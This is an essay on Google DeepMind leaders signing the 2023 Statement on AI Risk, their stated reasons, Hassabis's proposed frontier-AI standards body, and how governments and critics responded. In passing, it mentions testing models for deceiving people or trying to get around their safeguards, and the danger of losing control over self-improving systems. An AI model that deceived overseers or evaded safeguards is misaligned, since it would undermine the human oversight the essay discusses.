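# Google DeepMind leaders and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

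## The Statement and who signed it at Google DeepMind

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published it on 30 May 2023 with the names of several hundred signatories, including scientists, executives and public figures.

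Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was third on the list of signatories, after the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Google had formed his lab about a month earlier, in April 2023, by merging its own research team, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the London company that Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The merged lab was meant to build Google's most capable AI models. The heads of its two main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Kevin Roose (2023) remarked that it was unusual for executives to call for tighter regulation of a technology that many of them were racing to build.

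### Why one sentence

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought a single sentence would win broader agreement than a long letter. Krueger also wanted to make it easier for researchers to discuss extinction from AI. He later told Canadian members of parliament that the topic had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

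The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave much the same reason in a short preamble on the web page of its *Statement on AI Risk*. CAIS staff wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A concern becomes common knowledge only when the people who share it also know that others do. A researcher who worries in private and assumes that colleagues would laugh can see from Hassabis's name on a public list that he is worried too. For that purpose, the names matter more than the wording, which mainly has to avoid putting off potential signatories.

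Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers were real and what to do about them. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He called the one-sentence statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. CAIS first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then spread to several of the big labs, where some employees signed it.

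### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had already published a longer and more demanding open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, but according to Roose, few came from the leading labs. Google did not take up the request. Steve Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was not ready to pause.

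Some DeepMind researchers signed the letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a repost of the names on the blog Career Settler, includes three near the top, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. All three went on to sign the Statement. Hassabis, Legg and the lab's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, do not appear among the first 200 or so names, where the organisers put their best-known supporters. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, so other DeepMind staff may be further down, though it is hard to believe the organisers would have listed the head of DeepMind there.

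The pause letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which was specific enough to check whether a lab had complied. Google DeepMind's leaders did not sign it. Two months later they signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that does not specify who should act, what they should do, which systems are covered or for how long.

### What a signer agreed to

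The Statement calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI", which could mean reducing it by a little or a lot, and does not specify a level at which the risk would be low enough. The wording does assume that this risk exists. That is the most substantial point a signer concedes, and it is compatible with very different estimates, such as those of three signers, Ibrahim, Hinton and Amodei. Three years after the Statement, Orianna Rosa Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, asked Ibrahim how likely she thought extinction was. Ibrahim answered, "It's not zero," and said anything more precise would be a guess. Royle also cited Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% within three decades and Amodei's 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", which is a wider category than extinction.

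The Statement gives no date or mechanism for extinction. Extinction might come through misuse, such as somebody using an AI system to design a pathogen, or through loss of human control over a system with goals of its own. A signer may believe in either route, or both. The Statement also doesn't specify what sort of AI is dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's staff attributed the risk to "advanced, future AI systems" in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but nobody signed the press release.

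The phrase "should be a global priority" also leaves open whose priority it should be. Governments are the obvious candidates, since they handle the two risks the Statement uses for comparison, pandemics and nuclear war. A laboratory's chief executive could sign sincerely and still expect others to do most of the work.

The word "alongside" is weaker than most retellings suggest. It puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but someone who thinks nuclear war deserves ten times the attention could still sign. CAIS went further in the headline of its own press release, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Royle also wrote that the signers wanted the world to treat the risk as seriously as nuclear war. Many of them may well think so, but they signed a weaker claim.

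The Statement's comparison of AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war doesn't imply a particular policy. States deal with nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and deterrence, and with pandemics through surveillance, vaccines and public health agencies. People who want an international inspectorate for AI can cite the Statement, as can people who only want more research funding.

Above all, the Statement contains no promise to slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, had complained that the pause letter did not go far enough and argued for an indefinite halt. He signed the Statement, and so did Hassabis, who was running one of the labs Yudkowsky wanted to stop. Both could sign without inconsistency because the 22 words are compatible with thinking that the way to reduce the risk is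 to stop building advanced AI, or that it is for a careful lab to build it first. Krueger and Hendrycks wanted this breadth, but it also means that nobody can point to a particular model or product launch as a breach of the Statement.

Someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy, or so remote that governments should ignore it, could not honestly sign the Statement. In 2023 that view was respectable in the industry, and the leaders of one large company held it openly.

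### The names from the lab

CAIS printed a title and an affiliation beside most names. The table lists some of the lab's signatories with their titles as CAIS printed them, but the grouping by role is not CAIS's.

| Role | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Executives | Demis Hassabis (CEO); Shane Legg (Chief AGI Scientist and Co-Founder); Lila Ibrahim (COO); Vijay Bolina (Chief Information Security Officer) |
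| Policy and responsibility | Allan Dafoe (AGI Strategy and Governance Team Lead); Helen King (Senior Director of Responsibility and Strategic Advisor to Research); Matthew Botvinick (Senior Technology and Policy Advisor) |
| Safety research | Rohin Shah (Alignment Team Lead); Geoffrey Irving (Scalable Alignment Team Lead); Victoria Krakovna and Mary Phuong (Research Scientists) |
| Other research and product | David Silver (Professor of Computer Science, also at University College London); Ian Goodfellow (Principal Scientist); Noah Fiedel (Director, Research and Engineering); Tris Warkentin (Director of Product Management) |

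AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The names in the last row of the table are more informative than those of the safety researchers, who could be expected to sign because they had chosen to work on the problem. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Goodfellow co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Fiedel and Warkentin had jobs close to building and releasing models. So concern about extinction, at least in the mild form that signing the Statement required, was not confined to safety researchers.

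It is harder to say how many of the lab's staff signed, because saved copies of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page break off at a "Show More" button. A 2024 printout of the *Statement on AI Risk* lists 19 people with a Google DeepMind affiliation above that button. A much longer copy, saved on 4 October 2024, lists 64, of whom 61 gave their affiliation as Google DeepMind, in various spellings, and three as plain DeepMind. Three of the 64 also held university posts. CAIS sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and 60 of the 64, including Hassabis, are in the scientists' column.

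Even that copy ends in a "Show More" button, so 64 is a minimum. The copy lists about 30 names from OpenAI and about 15 from Anthropic. Google DeepMind had the most signatories of the three, but it was also by far the largest employer.

Most of the senior people signed early. A third-party mirror of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), from an archived copy dated 31 May 2023, lists 33 people from the lab, including everyone in the table. Other well-known researchers, such as Nando de Freitas and Timothy Lillicrap, appear in the 2024 copies but not in the mirror. Since the mirrored list is also incomplete, the rise from 33 to 64 does not reliably show how many people signed later.

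The Center for AI Safety does not seem to update signatories' affiliations. A 2026 copy of its page still lists Ibrahim as chief operating officer, although Royle reported that by August of that year she was the lab's chief AI readiness officer. Anca Dragan, who later joined Google DeepMind, is listed as a professor at Berkeley. Suleyman, the third of DeepMind's founders, had left to run the start-up Inflection AI and signed as its chief executive. All three founders are therefore on the list, but only two count towards the lab's total.

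Google executives outside Google DeepMind signed too. James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave his affiliation as Google-Alphabet (Alphabet is Google's parent company). The vice presidents Marian Rogers Croak, Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias are also listed under Google or Google-Alphabet.

Three other names are missing from the October 2024 copy: Pichai, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior researcher at the lab who became its chief in 2026. Because the list in that copy is cut off, their absence alone doesn't prove that they didn't sign. There is a little more evidence about Pichai. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), which compares how openly AI companies discuss extreme risks, credits Google DeepMind with three leadership signatures, those of Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim. The same entry contrasts Pichai's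 public remarks with those of the lab's leaders, and it would probably have mentioned his signature if he had signed. But it leaves out Manyika, so its count of Google executives is incomplete and doesn't show whether Dean or Kavukcuoglu signed.

CAIS wrote in its press release that "leaders from Meta", which owns Facebook, "have not signed". Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research, had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, but he was the only one of the three who did not sign. LeCun has called talk of existential risk "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also treated the risk as less urgent than present-day harms. The October 2024 copy of the list includes two Meta employees, a research scientist and a marketing director, but nobody from the company's leadership. The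 signatures from Google DeepMind are somewhat more telling because the leaders of a large AI company could evidently decline to sign.

### Personal or corporate signatures

CAIS staff confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, according to the press release. The sign-up form in the 2024 printout has fields for a name, work email address, title and affiliation, and signers then had to answer a verification email. CAIS said in Business Insider's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* that it took additional steps with high-profile names.

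These checks confirm who a person is and, through the work address, where they work, but not that their employer approved. All the signatories are individuals, not companies. Roose's account of how the sentence spread, with some employees at the labs choosing to sign, also suggests that these were personal decisions. However, CAIS printed job titles without the customary note that affiliations are for identification only, and its publicity emphasized those positions by calling the signers "leaders of the major AI labs". When a chief executive, a chief operating officer and a co-founder all sign under their titles, most readers will assume that the lab agrees.

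When Business Insider covered the Statement, DeepMind commented as a company. It said that AI would have "a transformative impact on society" and that it was essential to recognise the "potential opportunities, risks and downsides". It also mentioned its AI Principles, its commitment to responsible development and its work with policymakers. The comment, as Business Insider reported it, did not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war.

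## The case that the signatures were a sincere warning

DeepMind's comment to the press didn't mention extinction, but Shane Legg had discussed it publicly as early as 2011, when he answered emailed questions for LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and the dangers of AI. DeepMind was then a year old, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

The interviewer asked Legg what probability he gave to human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He put the probability of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

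A range that wide suggests Legg was very unsure. The question was also about badly made AI, so his answer may not be his estimate of the overall risk. Still, even the low end is a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies. Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought awareness of the danger was too low, but he also worried that large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

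Legg seems unlikely to have invented this fear to promote a product, since DeepMind had no chatbot to sell in 2011 and he himself described the serious study of AGI risk as fringe. He has also stuck to his forecast. In the interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. In September 2026 he gave the Financial Times the same odds and the same year for what he calls "minimal AGI", according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

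Similar early evidence exists about Demis Hassabis. Alan Eustace, a former Google executive, led the team that visited DeepMind in 2013, the year before Google bought it. He told TIME that Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's long-term effects on society before anyone had invented it. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook, partly, he said, because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical "red lines" and Facebook did not. The Google deal had other attractions, but by his own account he gave up money partly for safety.

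The same article was published in January 2023, four months before the Statement. In it, Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could badly damage civilisation, and he compared some of its developers to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

By then Hassabis did have a commercial interest in caution. OpenAI's ChatGPT had just become a sensation, while DeepMind was only considering a limited release of its own chatbot, Sparrow. A company that has fallen behind gains if the leader slows down. TIME also described a decision that is hard to reconcile with the warning. In 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, a study that showed how to get more capable models from the same computing power. The lab's ethics board had discussed whether this would help less scrupulous firms, but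 DeepMind went ahead, partly because, in Hassabis's words, "we weren't the only people to know". Much of his later case for building AGI rests on the same argument, that others will build it anyway.

### How Hassabis explains his signature

*The Infinity Machine* (Sebastian Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis based on long interviews, gives his fullest explanation for signing. Hassabis said he "thought long and hard" about it and would have liked an extra sentence on AI's potential benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea, which he associated with Yann LeCun of Meta, that there was no risk at all. He said nobody knew the probability or the timescale, but the risk was "nonzero". He thought the Statement had worked, because anyone who dismissed the safety debate would now have to explain away the views of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and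 Hassabis himself.

This account is believable, partly because it is modest. Hassabis doesn't claim he expected extinction or wanted to stop anything. His stated purpose also matches the one the Center for AI Safety gave at the time. The book came out almost three years after the Statement, so he had time to tidy up his reasons, but his interviews in between are broadly consistent with this account.

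Hassabis, who calls himself a "cautious optimist", has not given a probability of extinction, as Legg has. "Nonzero" could mean one in a million, although he also told Mallaby that he suspected the risk was "significant". Others in the industry are much more specific. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

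In October 2023, Demis Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted international bodies like the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments, and CERN, the jointly funded European physics laboratory. An IPCC for AI would give governments a shared account of the danger. In a CERN for AI, researchers from different countries would work together on the last steps towards AGI instead of racing one another.

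In February 2025, after an inconclusive AI summit in Paris, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI only work when most nations agree to them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said, citing climate as an example.

*Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* (Eadicicco and Stewart, June 2025) reported Demis Hassabis's two main fears: that the technology would fall into the wrong hands, and that autonomous models would lack the guardrails to keep them under control. Either could, at worst, lead to extinction.

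Hassabis spoke alongside Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the forum's transcript, Hassabis said that he and his colleagues had thought about the risks since DeepMind began. He called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but said that making the systems safe would be much harder if projects raced one another. So in his view the danger depends heavily on how people build AGI, which is why he can warn about the danger without thinking that he should stop building AGI.

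### Why he builds it anyway

Hassabis expects enormous benefits from AGI. In April 2025, he said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that AGI could be "the most beneficial technology ever invented" if people built it responsibly. He mentioned new energy sources, new materials and cures for perhaps all diseases. In July 2026, he guessed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI's effect would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

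If he is right about this, never building AGI would be terrible too, because people would go on dying of diseases it could have cured. That is a good reason to want AGI eventually, but a much weaker reason to want it soon, since extinction is permanent and a cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone born afterwards.

The case for building AI now depends on what other people will do. Hassabis made this point to Mallaby when criticising LeCun, who thinks that engineers will find a safe way to build AI and then use it. Even if LeCun built it correctly, Hassabis asked, "what's to stop half the world building it the wrong way?" One careful lab can't make the world safe by behaving well or, by the same reasoning, by closing. If it closed, its rivals would carry on, and the people leading the field would be less careful on average. Hassabis has long wanted DeepMind to lead by example.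 TIME described his ambition for it to be a "standard bearer" of safe and ethical research in a field where others cared more about speed.

Legg gave a more technical reason in 2011. When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and that an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky" without a more concrete understanding. This argument has some merit, because it is hard to test safety methods on systems that don't exist. But it supports building systems to study them and stopping when they become dangerous, not racing to build the most capable ones.

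### Should a lab that believes the warning stop?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) raised the obvious objection: "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?" The question came up that September because Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had just resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hassabis says he believes the same warning that led Coxon to resign, but he has stayed.

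A serious weakness of his argument about rivals is that every lab can use it. Each can say it is more careful than the others and must therefore keep up with them, and if they all do this, they create the race they say they fear. A strong competitor also makes the race faster. Chinchilla, for example, showed all the other labs how to use their computers more efficiently.

Hassabis replies that only a coordinated slowdown would help. When Mallaby asked about the March 2023 pause letter, Hassabis said he hadn't signed it because only the signatories would have stopped, and nobody could have monitored them or made China join. He thought even a ten-year moratorium could backfire, because chips and data centres would keep improving, and when it ended a talented programmer at home might have enough computing power to build what only a few companies could build before. He said that at present there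 were "only a few leading actors, and we all know each other".

The point about chips is a good objection to a moratorium that covers only software, but governments could avoid much of the problem by also limiting the production of advanced chips. The point also doesn't explain why one company shouldn't slow down today. To explain that, Hassabis has to argue that the company's rivals would overtake it.

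He came closest to endorsing a pause at Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for one, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to stop developing bigger models. "I think so," he answered, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. He then described his old dream of a CERN for AI. But he also said a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

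People worried about AI safety were delighted by the promise to stop if everyone else stopped. Nonzero was less enthusiastic, and fairly remarked that this was easy to say because nobody expected the other companies to agree. It still preferred Hassabis to Amodei and Sam Altman as a steward of the technology, because Hassabis had long wanted institutions for international cooperation, while Amodei had written about using AI to give democracies military superiority.

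Hassabis made similar remarks elsewhere that month. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said "it may be a good thing" if component shortages slowed AI down. On stage with Amodei, he said a "slightly slower pace" might be good, although it would require coordination. Amodei said he would also like more time. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the US stopped selling them chips, he said, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

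Hassabis asked for a slower race, but earlier in the same conversation he had talked with some pride about returning to the top of the leaderboards. He said his lab had regained the "intensity" of a start-up and was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly".

This is consistent if he is right that slowing down unilaterally would achieve nothing. But his sincerity is hard to judge from his answers about a pause, because someone who cared only about winning could say and do the same things. A better test is whether he has tried to bring about the coordination he says he is waiting for.

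### The standards body

Hassabis made his most concrete attempt on 14 July 2026, when he published the essay on frontier AI. He wrote that competition was so intense that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He said that people could solve the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time, but that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that".

Hassabis proposed that the US set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. He wanted AI companies to provide most of the new body's money, so that it could hire top researchers and afford the computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and he told Axios that most members should be independent (*Google DeepMind's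 Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The plan would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that passes the thresholds counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whichever country it comes from. Weaker models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. At first, labs voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
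3. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a lab can't deploy a frontier model in the US unless it passes.
4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter. It initially consults the labs about them, but later writes its own and keeps them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass.

Hassabis also wanted frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. If the situation became serious enough, the body could take further steps, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

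That clause is his answer to the objection that he should stop. He had said for years that a slowdown needed coordination, and here he named an organisation that could do it. According to Axios, he spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published. He described AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots" and wanted the body to start work "before year-end". Compulsory tests would also apply to Google's own Gemini models, so he was asking for the government to have the power to keep his own products off the market. However, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a fear of regulatory capture, since start-ups would find the tests harder to navigate than Google would.

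As a response to extinction risk, though, the proposal has gaps. Hassabis mentioned the slowdown in only part of a sentence and didn't say what would trigger it, who would decide, how long it would last or what would happen to a lab that refused. He also set no date for making the tests compulsory. The tests come just before release, which is late for one of the dangers he described, the loss of control over systems that improve themselves, because a lab could build and run such a system internally for months before it had anything to release.

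An American body would also have limited reach, because it could keep a Chinese model out of the American market but couldn't stop a Chinese lab from training one. Hassabis hoped that the US effort would lead to shared international standards. In January he had said that a pause would be no use unless the whole world took part, so by his own reasoning the body would be only a start.

In the essay, Hassabis wrote about cyber, nuclear and biological threats, keeping control of AI systems, and "unknown issues", but he didn't use the word "extinction". A cynic could say that he had softened the warning because he now wanted something from Washington. Another possible explanation is that officials find it easier to act on the threat of a cyberattack than on the threat of humanity's end.

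In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers listed two of Hassabis's rivals, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. Altman had his own plan for a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Amodei wanted a government agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. That would have been tougher than at least the first stage of Hassabis's plan, which was voluntary.

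### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis then wrote on X that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

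This looks like a small step beyond his position at Davos, where he had wanted the whole world to agree first. Now he was backing an appeal to companies. But he was still only endorsing a direction, and the heads of his main rivals had already said much the same, so it carried little commercial risk.

Legg was similarly careful when he spoke to the Financial Times that month. According to 凤凰网科技, he said AI's capabilities were growing very fast and the industry must not let them get ahead of safety. Amodei had suggested releasing frontier models more slowly without stopping research altogether. Legg thought this was worth considering, but said people needed to discuss seriously how to do it. He was working for one of the companies in an arms race that he had worried, fifteen years earlier, would start once companies took AGI seriously.

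At Davos, Hassabis had put AGI five to ten years away. By October he expected it within two or three, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The article also attributes to him, without a date, the view that it is wrong to regulate something people don't yet understand, because bad regulation does more harm than none. If he said this recently, it is hard to reconcile with compulsory tests for frontier models, though he may have been thinking of fixed laws rather than tests that experts revise every few months. Even so, if he expects AGI in two or three years, waiting to understand it before regulating it would leave very little time for either.

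## How governments and critics responded

Governments' first responses to the Statement, which came out in May 2023, were prompt but vague. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that reports of a risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars" would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them. He didn't say whether he agreed with the signers. His government still planned to leave AI to the existing regulators in each sector, as it had proposed in a white paper two months earlier.

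A reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that AI was a very powerful technology, that people had to mitigate its risks before enjoying its benefits, and that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. She did not say whether Biden agreed. She also called the Statement a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", apparently confusing it with the pause letter, which Musk had signed in March.

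The next day another reporter asked National Security Council spokesman John Kirby whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House transcript, Kirby spoke of AI's promise and peril, mentioned a recent meeting with technology executives, and then said, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." He may have meant AI in general rather than the warning.

On 24 May, six days before the Statement, Sunak discussed AI risks with the chief executives of Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). In a joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they wrote that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures and international cooperation. The executives also agreed to work with a new government taskforce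 on AI, which had £100 million of initial funding. It isn't clear who brought up existential threats or how long they spent on them.

In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the full one-sentence statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and said there was a narrowing window to guide the technology responsibly. She then proposed a global panel on AI like the IPCC, with scientists, technology companies and independent experts. Hassabis made the same comparison in the Guardian a month later.

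The Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, before the Statement was published, so the Statement can't have been its origin. In the same speech, von der Leyen announced that the EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its supercomputers. She evidently took the Statement as a reason to steer AI and saw no conflict between that and helping more companies build it.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

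In June 2023, days after the Statement, Sunak announced on a visit to Washington that Britain would host a global summit on AI. It opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park. The timing and Sunak's remarks the week before the summit suggest that it was connected to the Statement.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the Statement in full. He called loss of control over AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". This is the best evidence that the labs' signatures mattered to a government, because his argument depends on who was giving the warning.

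It is much harder to show that the Statement caused the summit, because Sunak had discussed existential threats with the executives before the Statement appeared. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day as the Statement, said that 10 Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk.

People close to the events gave other explanations. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said Sunak did not begin warning about AI in earnest until after the pause letter in March, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work by the G7 and others. Other observers saw an attempt to attract technology companies and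 regain international influence after Brexit.

Google DeepMind also had more direct ways to influence the British government than signing a public statement. NBC Chicago reported that the lab was closely informing the government's approach to AI before the summit. Even if the lab changed Sunak's mind, it may have done so in private meetings. The Statement gave two European leaders a quotation and a justification, but nobody has shown that Sunak would have skipped the summit without it.

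The measures Sunak announced were modest compared with the danger. He set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, since AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he also said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. According to ITPro Today, he did not say whether companies would have to submit their models. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI "and then you do nothing about it". That was a little unfair, since the institute would test models, but Sunak had not obliged the labs to do anything.

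Hassabis approved of the summit's emphasis. He told reporters that long-term risks deserved as much attention as near-term ones such as bias, and that nobody should wait "till the eve of AGI" to discuss AGI risk.

### The warning as publicity

The most common objection in the press was that the warning advertised the product. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful" (*Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, 2023). Wong argued that executives who compare their work to nuclear fission are also telling investors that they would be foolish to stay out. He thought the warning also protected companies from blame, because they could later reply that they had begged for regulation. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance, called the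 warning "really sophisticated PR".

Technology columnist Brian Merchant had made a similar argument about Altman in March, before the Statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted his view that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy.

Most of these critics had OpenAI in mind, but HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* applied the objection to DeepMind. More than a decade earlier, when Hassabis and Shane Legg first sought money from investors such as Peter Thiel, they spoke openly about the existential danger of AGI, and they got their funding. This weakens one argument for their sincerity, which is that DeepMind had no chatbot to sell when Legg gave his early warning in 2011. The company still needed funding at the time.

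Still, the story shows only that the danger didn't deter investors, not that the founders invented it to attract them. Founders who believed in the danger would also have had good reason to mention it.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Wong that the signatures from the labs could reflect genuine concern. Wong noted that Altman had written about the threat before OpenAI existed. He accepted that at least some signers seemed earnest, and quoted Yoshua Bengio, a university professor with no chatbot to promote, who said, "If it's an existential risk, we may have one chance, and that's it." Bender said that even if the concern was genuine, the companies still had to explain why they were building something so dangerous. Hassabis tries to answer this objection with his argument about rivals.

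The Statement would also have been an odd advertisement, because Hendrycks, who organised it, used the publicity to attack the companies whose leaders had signed. He told Wong that the public needed to end an "arms race" in which corporations were putting AI development ahead of safety. The Statement also left out a sentence about AI's benefits that Hassabis had wanted and that an advertiser would presumably have insisted on.

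None of this rules out a mixture of motives, since an executive can believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors. The publicity objection is a strong explanation of why signing had so little downside for Hassabis, but it is less convincing about his reasons for signing.

### Rules that favour large firms

A company can also gain from a warning that leads to rules its competitors find harder to follow. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, noted on Twitter that it was unclear who funded CAIS and speculated that the publicity might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this with how Facebook had asked for regulation and then got a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding.

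Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, went further and told Wong that the calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape the agency and make it ineffective. Safiya Noble, who studies the internet at UCLA, said that researchers had for decades been asking for specific rules about fairness and justice, while the companies talked about rules that suited their interests.

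Altman's behaviour gave the critics some support. Days after he asked the US Senate for regulation, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU's rules were too strict, but he soon withdrew the threat. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* adds that within fifteen months of calling regulation "essential", Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Because this evidence is about Altman, the case against Google DeepMind has to rest on Google's own lobbying.

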